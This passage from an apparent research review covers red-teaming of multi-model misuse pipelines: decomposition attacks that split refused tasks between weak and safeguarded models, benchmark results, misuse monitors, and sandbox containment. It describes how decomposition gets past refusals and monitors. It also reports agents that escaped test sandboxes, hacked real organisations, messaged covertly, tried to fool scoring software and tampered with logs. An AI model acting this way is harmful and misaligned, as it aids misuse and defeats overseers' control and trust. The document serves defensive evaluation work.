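The confirmation tasks must be held out, meaning that nobody used them to choose models, write prompts or adjust the scaffold. The red team should fix the 10 pipelines before anyone runs them on these tasks and report only the held-out scores, because the best of many screening scores is partly due to luck. Near-copies of the screening tasks would defeat the purpose of holding tasks out, so it helps if different people write the two sets.

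The red team can also check whether it was right to discard the other 5,724 pipelines by drawing 60 of them at random and putting them through the same screening. If none does well enough to reach the top 10, the red team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the discarded pipelines would have. But 5% is still about 286 pipelines, so this check can reveal a bad shortlist without ruling out a rare combination that works much better than the rest.

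## Experiments that pair a weak model with a safeguarded one

Unlike a threat report, an experiment can measure how much a second model adds, by giving the same tasks to a pipeline and to each of its components alone. Jones and colleagues did this for four kinds of task in a paper published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They ran the models in April and May 2024, and developers have since replaced all of them with better ones, so the comparisons between conditions are more useful today than the success rates.

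### Vulnerable code

In the largest experiment, the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw, the kind someone might try to slip into a shared software project. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 cases. A safeguarded model first wrote the program without the flaw, and a weak model then added it. Jones and colleagues tried every pairing of three safeguarded models (Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest) with five weak, open-weight ones.

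They also tested each model alone, using two controls. In one, they asked for the finished program, flaw included, in a single prompt. In the other, called single-model decomposition, the same model wrote the program without the flaw and then edited it to add the flaw. GPT-4 judged all 12,000 outputs and counted one as a success only if the program performed its intended task and contained the flaw.

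| Weak model | Alone, single prompt | Alone, task split | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% |

The largest gain came from pairing Llama 2 70B with Opus. Together they succeeded in 42.7% of cases, while Llama alone succeeded in at most 3.3%. Opus alone scored 0% in both controls because it refused every time.

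The gain came from Opus writing a good enough program, which Llama couldn't do. Llama's refusals don't explain the gain. It refused 46% of the single prompts but only 3% of the requests in the split task, where it still nearly always failed.

The Mistral and Mixtral rows are less dramatic. Both models did worse when they split the task and handled every part themselves. In most pairings, a better starting program more than made up for this loss, but Mixtral with Haiku did no better than Mixtral with a single prompt.

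Jones and colleagues conclude that success rises as either component improves, but refusals complicate the evidence about the weak component. Llama 2 13B refused about 84% of the time at the editing step, even when Claude had written the program, while the 70B version almost never did. Much of the difference in their success rates therefore comes from refusals rather than skill, which also helps explain why the 7B model beat the 13B one. A real attacker could have trained the refusals away, so the success rates for the two smaller Llama models are probably lower than an attacker could achieve.

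Opus was the best partner for four of the five weak models, but often not by much. For Llama 2 70B, replacing Haiku with Opus added about 4 points, and each rate had a standard error of nearly 3. Haiku, a cheaper safeguarded model, was therefore almost as useful to this attacker as Opus, the developer's best. A developer that ran multi-model tests only on its largest model would have missed the risk from the smaller one.

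### Images, hacking scripts and tweets

For the image experiment, Jones and colleagues paired OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which refuses to make explicit images, with the open-weight model Stable Diffusion, which makes poor ones. DALL-E produced an ordinary picture and Stable Diffusion edited it. On three sets of 100 prompts, the pair succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time, compared with 4%, 2% and 12% for the better of the two models alone. The researchers scored the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method produced each one, so this result doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgement.

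The hacking-script experiment used automated decomposition, in which the weak model proposes harmless exercises and learns from the safeguarded model's solutions. Claude 3 Opus wrote the 130 tasks. Mixtral paired with Opus succeeded on 21.5% of them, while the best result for a weak model alone was 10.8%, from Mixtral with a single prompt. Mistral 7B was too weak to benefit much, and rose from 2.3% to at most 6.2%.

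Haiku's results show why the decomposition control is necessary. Haiku succeeded 3.8% of the time with a single prompt and 10.8% when it proposed the exercises, solved them and wrote the final script itself. Its refusals fell from 85% to 55%. A tester who compared pipelines only with single prompts would have attributed some of the rise in success to combining models. When Opus solved the exercises, Haiku succeeded 13.1% of the time, but the difference from 10.8% is within the margin of error. Both models in that pipeline were safeguarded, so an attacker doesn't always need an open-weight model.

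In the last experiment, the attacker wrote tweets meant to lower a particular user's opinion of a politician. To avoid manipulating real people, the researchers had GPT-4 predict how each user would react, based on tweet histories from accounts that a Russian disinformation operation had run. Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3% of the time with a single prompt, 68.0% when it split the task into parts by itself, and 71.7% with help from Opus, so most of the improvement came from splitting the task.

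Using Opus made a bigger difference when the same tweets had to work on two users at once. The three rates in that case were 17.7%, 25.3% and 33.7%, so splitting and combining each added about 8 points. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that combination helps more on harder tasks. That is plausible, but one comparison between simulated audiences is weak evidence for it.

### Weaknesses of the early experiments

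Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge because some of them struggled to tell whether the code was correct without help from a language model, and hiring security experts to check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. If GPT-4 made the same mistakes in every condition, the rates would be wrong but still in the right order. If it tended to mark polished code as correct, it would have inflated the rates for the pipelines, where a stronger model wrote most of the program. The researchers did not include GPT-4 among the tested models, because language models tend to score their own output more highly, and they did not tune the attacks to raise its scores. Judge error is unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but it could easily account for Mixtral's rise from 25% to 31%.

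The tasks are synthetic too. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming questions and later answered them as part of the pipelines, so the questions may suit its strengths. The 300 cases are built on 100 questions, with three cases per question. Cases that share a question are likely to succeed or fail together, so the published error margins are somewhat too narrow.

A larger gap is that Jones and colleagues compared combining models with only weak attempts at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Their experiments therefore establish that combining models can work better than asking either one plainly, but not that it is an attacker's best option.

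Refusals also vary between models. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not refuse the example tasks printed in the earlier paper, so an attacker could have used either model without a second one. To test what an attacker gains by combining models, evaluators need tasks that the safeguarded model in the test refuses.

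### Building tasks that require a combination

Brown and colleagues built a set of such tasks, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, and revised the paper in 2026. Each question has to meet three conditions:

- The weak model can't answer it, since otherwise the attacker needs no help.
- The safeguarded model refuses it, since otherwise the attacker can ask directly.
- A helpful-only model can answer it, since otherwise a failed attack might only mean that the question is beyond every model.

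Existing question sets are too easy for weak models, are not refused by safeguarded ones, or both. WMDP is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused less than 0.1% of its questions. HarmBench contains openly harmful requests, but most of the weak models that Brown and colleagues tried scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime sections with a simple jailbreak. The researchers also tried starting from difficult mathematics questions and from standard jailbreak tasks, but no question from either source met their criteria for difficulty and refusal.

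They therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones, and put the results through three filters.

| Stage | Biology questions left |
|---|---|
| Candidates from GPT-4.1 | 4,800 |
| DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet refuses | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B usually answer wrongly | 50 |

"Usually" in the last row means in at least four runs out of five. About 1% of the candidates survived, although the three batches in the paper's appendix total 7,500 candidates, which would make it 0.7%. The same process produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

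The last filter removed 96% of the 1,227 questions that reached it. If the weak models had been guessing among four options, hundreds of questions would have remained. So small open-weight models could already answer most of the questions that Claude refused, and an attacker would have gained little from a pipeline for those questions.

That limits the conclusions the final 50 questions can support. They work well for comparing methods of attack, since every method is tested on the same questions and has room to succeed or fail. They also seem to measure real ability. Across ten models with low refusal rates, scores on the new questions closely tracked general skill in biology (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), while scores on WMDP's biology questions barely did (0.11).

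The filters are designed to keep the questions where combining models helps most, so the success rate on this set doesn't estimate how often attackers would succeed on harmful questions in general. Even as a prediction for similar questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points because there are only 50 questions. The paper's margins of 2 or 3 points are too small to include that uncertainty.

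The answer key is also unverified. Brown and colleagues treat agreement among three strong models as a proxy for correctness, so a mistake that all three share counts as the right answer. The attacker's model also sees the four options before it splits the question, but someone planning a real project wouldn't have a list that includes the right answer. A high score is evidence that the pipeline can recover specialist knowledge, but it falls well short of showing that someone could use that knowledge.

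### Decomposition against jailbreaks

Brown and colleagues gave the 50 biology questions to seven commercial models. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question, passed the parts to the commercial model being tested, and chose a final answer from the replies. They compared this with four published jailbreak methods and allowed each method 12 calls to the commercial model per question. The decomposition column below shows results for their improved version, which used a Qwen model trained on harmless exam questions to split questions better.

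| Commercial model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Decomposition clearly outperformed the best jailbreak against GPT-5 and o3. It did no better than the best jailbreak against either Claude model, and it did worse against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. The results for GPT-4o were too close to tell which method did better.

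Brown and colleagues say that decomposition is most effective against the safest models. Its large advantage came against GPT-5, on which jailbreaks failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused direct questions nearly as consistently, but jailbreaks worked on it almost half the time, so refusal of direct questions doesn't explain the difference. This fits Jones and colleagues' argument that combining models would remain useful after developers had made refusals hard to defeat, though GPT-5 is only one model, and a red team with more than 12 calls might have found a better jailbreak.

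The scoring exaggerates the gap between decomposition and jailbreaking for GPT-5. A refusal scores zero, and the best jailbreak scored below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options. In the decomposition pipeline, Qwen could still choose an answer when GPT-5 refused to help. If every jailbreak failure had been a refusal and the attacker had guessed each time, the jailbreak would have scored about 39%, which is still below decomposition's score but much closer to it.

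GPT-5's safeguards also hindered decomposition somewhat. GPT-5 answered 48% of the sub-questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%. Both refused the rest, so the attacker had to work with answers to fewer than half of the sub-questions. In the formal models, by contrast, the attacker sends the safeguarded model only permitted requests.

Direct questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini already succeeded most of the time, so these models didn't meet the condition that the safeguarded model refuses. The cybersecurity questions had the same problem because models refused them less often, and decomposition brought only a modest gain. Evaluators have to repeat the refusal check for each model, because a benchmark that Claude refuses may not test combination for another developer's model.

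### Whether splitting alone explains the gain

A model has more chances to reason when it answers a dozen smaller questions than when it answers one large one, and some of the gain could come from that extra reasoning. Brown and colleagues checked this in two ways.

Using Qwen2.5-7B in every role of the decomposition served as a single-model control. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 33%, depending on the number of sub-questions, which is only slightly better than guessing. Training Qwen to split questions better made almost no difference when Qwen also had to answer them. It raised scores only when a stronger model supplied the answers.

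The researchers also tried decomposition on ordinary WMDP questions, which strong models answer willingly. With GPT-4.1 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x22B as the weak one, splitting a question gave lower accuracy than asking GPT-4.1 the whole question. But on the refused questions, accuracy rose with the number of sub-questions. Splitting probably loses some information and helps only when the attacker can't get a direct answer, since a generally good way to use extra computation should have helped in both cases.

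This control is imperfect because it changes the questions as well as the refusals. A smaller experiment comes closer to a matched comparison. On 126 easier biology questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the safeguarded model, decomposition scored 84%, against 40% for Llama alone. A version of Llama that the researchers trained not to refuse scored even higher. Red teams should therefore also put the questions directly to a helpful-only version wherever one exists, because an attacker could use such a version of an open-weight model instead of the decomposition pipeline.

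### Stronger open-weight models

Qwen2.5-7B is far weaker than the open-weight models a capable attacker would use. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four much larger models, without the improvements to the splitting step.

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
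| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

The gain from adding GPT-5 ranged from nothing for Qwen3-235B to 37 points for Llama 3.1 405B. Brown and colleagues attribute the low starting scores of Llama and Kimi K2 partly to refusals. The pipeline was partly a way around the open-weight models' own safeguards, so a comparison with helpful-only versions of those models would probably have shown smaller gains. The gain for Qwen3-235B may instead be understated, because a Qwen3 model helped set the answer key.

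Gemini added more than GPT-5 in every row, perhaps because it refuses less. But the best jailbreak scored 88.7% when used directly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the same as Gemini's best pairing in the table, so an attacker willing to use jailbreaks might not have needed the open-weight model.

A better weak model raises the pipeline's success rate, as Jones and colleagues predicted. But in these results it also raises what the attacker can do alone, so the gain from combining models can shrink even as the total rises. Qwen2.5-7B scored near chance alone and 50.6% with GPT-5, while Qwen2.5-72B reached 78% with GPT-5, a gain of only 10 points.

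Because Qwen scored 68% and 73%, the benchmark also no longer meets its own difficulty condition when the attacker has a large open-weight model. The filters kept only questions that were hard for Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, which were modest models even in 2025. Evaluators who want to test a current portfolio would have to rerun the difficulty filter with current open-weight models, and perhaps start from much harder material, because a 1% survival rate leaves little room for a stricter filter.

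An attacker whose own model is as capable as the safeguarded one may still have a reason to use both. Brown and colleagues give the example of someone whose computer runs a model at one token per second, while a company serves the same model at 100 tokens per second. The company may also have connected its version to tools or private data. A multiple-choice test with no time limit can't measure either advantage.

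### Detection as a second outcome

A red team should measure whether a pipeline gets detected, as well as whether it succeeds, because one that gets its user banned halfway through is less dangerous than one that nobody notices.

Brown and colleagues tested whether a detector could tell parts of the benchmark's harmful questions from parts of WMDP questions. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety filter, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on decomposition prompts. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

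Training on the same attacks favors the defender, who would rarely have such examples. But the harmless prompts also come from questions about hazardous subjects, so they are harder to recognize as harmless than most of a provider's real traffic would be.

The benchmark is named after stateful defences, which keep a record of a user's earlier requests. Brown and colleagues' version stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a model judge them together. Judging them together raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama 3 70B. It seems to help much only if the model can connect the prompts.

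Despite its AUC of 0.86, the defence raised many false alarms. When Brown and colleagues set it to catch 90% of the harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. That share stayed about the same even when as few as 1 in 4,000 of an attacker's prompts was harmful, whereas the share for prompt-by-prompt screening fell from 16% to almost zero. The defence's share of correct flags would be lower if attackers were rarer in a provider's real traffic than in the test. The defence also misses whatever the attacker sends from other accounts or to another company's models.

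*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports much better detection in a different setting. A user gives one AI agent a series of requests, typically seven, that add up to a harmful goal, and the agent carries them out with simulated tools. A second model monitors for misuse, rating each step as the transcript unfolds. Similar transcripts with harmless goals serve as a comparison. With false alarms limited to 10%, the monitor with the best AUC (0.96) flagged 96% of the harmful transcripts.

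The monitors were much worse at identifying when the harm took place. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. The monitor that caught 96% of the transcripts met this standard in 17% of them, and the monitor with the best timing did so in 50%. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. Both timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds using the same transcripts they used for scoring.

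For stopping misuse, it is better for a monitor to flag a conversation too early than too late. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags, and in all but one, something harmful had already appeared in the transcript. They also count a flag as a false alarm if the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most of the models they tried as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of such conversations. A provider looking for attackers might want those flags, since refused requests can be the clearest evidence of a decomposition attack.

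These detection rates probably don't apply to a pipeline of several models. The monitor in this benchmark reads everything, including the step where the agent completes the harmful goal, but in Jones and colleagues' pipelines that step happens on the attacker's own computer. A single open-weight model wrote all the agent messages and tool results in the benchmark. Pramod and colleagues caution that good scores aren't evidence of robustness against someone trying to avoid detection. To test detection in a multi-model pipeline, evaluators should give each provider's monitor only the requests that provider would have received.

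These experiments should also record whether each attempt succeeded and whether it was flagged. Suppose a pipeline succeeds in 50% of attempts and a monitor flags 60% of all attempts. The share that succeeds without a flag could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, depending on whether the flags fall mostly on successes or failures. The experiments should also record when each flag occurs, because if a ban comes after the safeguarded model has answered the last hard question, the attacker can still finish the task with the weak model.

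## Tests with agents that act over many steps

The experiments so far produced a text or an image that someone could judge. An agent uses tools to change something, such as a database or a company network, and its later steps depend on the changes it has already made. One agent may save a list of accounts that another opens an hour later, without the two exchanging a message. If the list is wrong, the project will fail even if the second agent does its own job perfectly.

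Small error rates compound over many steps. If a project has six steps and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, all six succeed in about 53% of attempts (0.9⁶). An attacker could raise this rate with a stronger model, or with a checker that spots failed steps so that the agent can retry them.

| Setup | Success per step | Success over six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 90% | 53% |
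| Stronger model | 95% | 74% |
| Checker that catches half of failures, one retry | 94.5% | 71% |
| Checker that catches every failure, one retry | 99% | 94% |

A checker that catches half of all failures helps almost as much as halving the model's error rate. A pipeline with a checker could therefore beat a single agent without one, regardless of which models the pipeline combines. So evaluators should give the single agent a checker too.

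Retries help an agent only if it can return to the state it was in before it failed. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment stateful if it keeps the effects of earlier actions, as a login page does when it locks an account after several wrong passwords. By contrast, an attacker studying a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like. The test plan should state which steps the agent can repeat. If evaluators reset a simulated network after every failure, they will overestimate what an attacker could do with only one attempt at a real network.

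An agent's own report is poor evidence of success. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to get information from three employees in turn and use each reply in the next step. The agent misread one reply, passed on the wrong value, and reported success throughout. The researchers caught the failure because they inspected the systems afterwards and found none of the required changes.

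### Whole tasks and split tasks

That task comes from DecompBench, the researchers' benchmark of 253 harmful tasks in 8 categories, including data theft, financial crime and harassment. The agents work with real software, such as databases, file storage and a chat service, but the data in it is invented.

To build the tasks, Kothamasu and colleagues first listed 335 neutral actions that the software allows, such as querying a database or posting a message. They then wrote 101 templates by hand. Each template is a dependency graph, a diagram of the steps with arrows from each step to the ones that need its output. A program filled in the steps with actions from the list, and GPT-4o turned each completed graph into a written task. Every task is supposed to meet four conditions:

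- The whole task is harmful.
- It takes several steps that depend on one another.
- No subtask is harmful in isolation, but together they complete the task.
- A weak helpful-only model can't do the whole task.

To check the third condition, the researchers ran each of the 1,522 subtasks separately through three safety filters, which labelled about 97% of them harmless. If the remaining 46 or so each belong to a different task, 18% of the tasks contain a subtask that looks harmful. The condition therefore holds for most of the benchmark, but perhaps not all of it.

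The fourth condition used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. The model refused none of the 253 whole tasks but also completed none of them.

Seven agents then attempted every task twice using the same public scaffold, once with the whole task in a single prompt and once with subtasks written by GPT-4o and given one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation after each subtask, so an agent could build on its earlier work only through what it left in the environment. They counted a task as refused if the agent declined any part of it, and as completed only if the agent passed every check.

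| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

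About three quarters of the checks use fixed rules, for example to test whether a particular database row exists. GPT-4o graded the rest, such as whether a forged document is convincing. Its verdicts matched one researcher's on 91% of a sample of 150, and an error rate of 9% is too low to explain a rise from 0% to 68%.

Splitting the tasks seems to have made them easier to complete, in addition to avoiding refusals. GPT-5-mini completed none of the roughly 30 whole tasks it didn't refuse in each run. When it received subtasks, it completed 72% of the tasks it didn't refuse. By then GPT-4o had worked out a plan, which may have been the hard part. To separate the two effects, evaluators would need to give both the whole and the split tasks to a helpful-only version of the same agent.

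The newest closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed fewer split tasks than the small models. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, based on a review of some transcripts. Refusals also explain part of the gap. Opus 5's completion rate was 25 percentage points lower than Haiku 4.5's, and its refusal rate was 8 points higher. Each larger model was run only once, but with 253 tasks the standard error is about 3 points, so a 25-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. In this test, a red team that used the most capable model for every role would have built a weaker attacker.

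DecompBench tests decomposition rather than combinations of models, because one agent does all the subtasks. GPT-4o plans for every agent, so the agents differ only in how they carry out the plan. The results still put an upper bound on what an attacker could gain by having a second model take over whenever Opus 5 refused. Even if that model never failed, completions could rise by at most 14.6 percentage points, to about 57%. The other 43% of tasks failed without a refusal, so the attacker would gain more from a model or checker that prevented ordinary mistakes. In three runs with GPT-5-mini, 57% of failures without a refusal began in the last third of the subtasks.

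A combination test would also need two more comparisons. The modified Llama, which served as the weak baseline, attempted only the whole tasks. It should also attempt the split tasks by itself, because it might complete some of them without help. A helpful-only version of the open-weight GLM-5.3 should attempt the whole tasks too, because GLM-5.3 is far stronger than the modified Llama.

Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks to be easy to split, and splitting had a smaller effect on tasks they had not designed. On the 365 tasks of MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark for agents, it raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 32.6% to 48.5%.

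### Changing one model at a time

To measure a composition gain, evaluators have to replace one model while holding everything else fixed. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source testing framework of the same name that makes this fairly easy. Evaluators give each agent a role, a model, instructions and tools, then choose the topology, meaning which agents can contact which others. In a star, for example, one agent coordinates the rest, while in a chain each agent hands its work to the next. Each scenario runs in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from everything else.

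Six memory settings control whether an agent can see its own actions, its own reasoning, the other agents' actions, the other agents' reasoning, the instructions so far, and the overall goal. The last setting is especially useful for misuse tests because evaluators could run the same pipeline with the goal hidden from the safeguarded model and then visible to it, and compare the refusals. They could also run the single-model decomposition control without new software by putting one model in every role.

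Hagag and colleagues' own experiments mostly concern structure and defences. On harmful browser tasks, the model Qwen3-235B succeeded 17% of the time alone and 36% in a star arrangement of agents, a difference of 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). They counted an attack as successful if any agent carried out a harmful action. A team has more chances to do that than a single agent, so some of the increase may come from the scoring rule. Scoring completion instead, which ORBIT also supports, would measure whether the attacker's project succeeded.

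A monitor that checked each action cut the star's success rate from 36% to 10%. But an attacker who controls the pipeline can leave such a monitor out, so only the providers' own monitors matter in a misuse test. Checking each action can also miss harm that is spread over several agents. In a coding test, the monitor cut the success rate of a single compromised agent from 72% to 12%, but a pair of colluding agents succeeded 30% of the time with or without it.

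### How subtask size affects refusals

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The users make ordinary requests, and the harm comes from the situation, such as a phishing email the agent has to deal with. The study therefore provides indirect evidence about deliberate misuse.

In one experiment, GPT-5 planned the work and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried it out. The researchers allowed 20 steps of computer use for each of 80 tasks and varied how many steps one subtask could take.

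| Maximum steps per subtask | Tasks refused by the planner | Tasks refused by the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 20 | 15 | 2 |

The planner refused three times as many tasks when it had to describe the whole job in one subtask. According to Ding and colleagues, this is because a large subtask forces the planner to spell out the risky plan, while a small one, such as typing a username, looks harmless. The operator hardly ever refused, whatever the size of the subtask.

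An attacker can use a helpful-only model as the planner, which removes the refusals that depended on subtask size in this experiment, so the results don't show that larger subtasks protect against misuse. Evaluators should test several subtask sizes and record refusals separately for each role, because only refusals by safeguarded models would remain in a real attack.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the operator would behave more safely if it could see all the subtasks together. They used 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone but not as part of the pipeline. Sonnet did something harmful in 28% of them when given the original instruction again, and in 79% when given the full list of subtasks. The gap is probably smaller on typical tasks, because the researchers chose these 43 for the contrast. Still, the result suggests that a provider could have every request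 in an attack and fail to recognise its purpose.

### Fixing the scaffold and the budget

Agent pipelines can use far more computation than single agents, and extra computation often raises success by itself. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore compares a group of agents with the best single agent given the same total computation, including what the group uses to coordinate. A 1,000-token message adds about 2,000 tokens to the group's total, because one agent writes it and another reads it.

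On harmless tasks, groups of agents usually do not beat a single agent given several tries. *PACE* (2026) pools results from many studies and finds that multi-agent systems scored higher in only 24% of 360 comparisons. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) offers one explanation: information gets lost when one agent passes work to another. Combining models for misuse has to overcome this loss, which is possible if the models refuse different requests or have different skills.

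Whether groups of agents outperform single agents can depend on the reasoning budget. In one study covered by *PACE*, groups led by about 8 points when each system had 100 tokens for reasoning, but single agents led from 500 tokens upward. Evaluators should therefore report success over a range of budgets.

Matching budgets on average isn't enough, because each turn gives an agent another chance to learn from the environment. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a single agent and a group both averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens, but the single agent took 7 turns and the group took 28. The paper's own protocol enforces a budget limit on each attempt and counts everything the agents generate, including hidden reasoning, tool commands and messages to one another.

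Evaluators should plot success against money as well as tokens, because prices differ so much between models. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) does this for 39 hacking challenges, with three attempts at each. The open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per attempt, about as many as Claude Opus 4.8 solved with a limit of $2.10. With the $2.10 limit, DeepSeek solved 86.4%. The 76.1% figure comes from the same runs, counting only solutions that cost $0.80 or less. This method produces a whole curve without extra runs, although an attacker who knew about the lower limit might have spent the money differently.

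Kassianik and colleagues also counted refusals separately. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored zero, but it earned 88% of the points on a set of defensive investigations, so the zero reflects its safeguards and not a lack of skill. Their software ended an attempt at the first refusal. In a multi-model test, the software should be able to send the refused step to another component, as an attacker would.

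Attackers can also spend money on improving an agent. Wei and colleagues gave a simulated attacker 8 hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36. The attacker could allow the agent more attempts or steps, revise its prompt after each failure, train the model on its own successes, or have the agent redesign its own workflow. The best method raised the agent's success rate on 36 hacking exercises from 58% to above 81%.

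That figure should be read with caution because the baseline is the success rate of a single attempt, while the best method, revising the prompt, used repeated attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them worked. The exercises came from a competition for high school students, and the model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, is now old. The study's more durable lesson is that evaluators should keep raising the number of attempts and steps until success levels off, and publish the evidence that it has. In a stateful environment, where the attacker gets only one attempt, they can raise only the number of steps.

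Pipelines and single agents should get the same tuning effort. If a red team tries 20 versions of a pipeline on 40 practice tasks, and every version has a true success rate of 50%, the best one will score about 65% on average through luck alone. Testing on fresh tasks removes that luck, but not any real improvement from 20 rounds of work. If the single agent got only one round, part of the measured gain from composition would come from tuning. The red team should give each side the same number of versions, practice tasks and staff hours, and freeze both before the final test.

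Repeated runs are also necessary, because the same agent can fail a task on one run and complete it on the next. Three runs per task is a reasonable minimum for the most important pipelines. Running a few tasks many times is a poor substitute for testing more tasks, since it provides little evidence of how the pipeline would do on different ones.

### Keeping the agents contained

In 2026, agents in cyber evaluations at two AI developers broke into real organisations' systems. Test plans should therefore cover containment from the start, along with the budget and the scoring rule.

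The larger incident happened at OpenAI in July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes without the safeguards of released products, so that the evaluation would measure their full ability. The sandboxes shared an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents exploited flaws in this server to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material to help with their test tasks.

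The agents also used the package server to exchange messages. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each in a separate sandbox. The agents tried to trick the scoring software into accepting false solutions and to tamper with logs. Checking outcomes in the environment does not protect against this if the agents can alter the check.

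OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that these occurred in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. The instructions had described the environment as simulated and offline, but someone had misconfigured it. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, so containment can fail even when the model isn't unusually ingenious.

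Isolation is harder in a multi-model test because the pipeline has to contact commercial models, which run on their developers' computers. Evaluators can keep the software that calls the models outside the sandbox and let only tool commands and their output pass in and out, so that the agents' tools have no route to the internet. Evaluators should also install all software packages beforehand and give each run its own credentials, because a shared server or password can connect sandboxes that are supposed to be separate.

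Every target should be a copy built for the test. Before each run, someone should check from inside the sandbox that outside addresses are unreachable, since telling the agents that the environment is offline doesn't disconnect it. The action logs should go to a machine that the agents can't reach. Scoring should happen on that machine too, using a snapshot of the environment from the end of the run.

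The OpenAI case also shows why evaluators need to write stopping rules before a test begins. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using the package server to communicate and move through the network, but decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after finding that agents had gained administrator access, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

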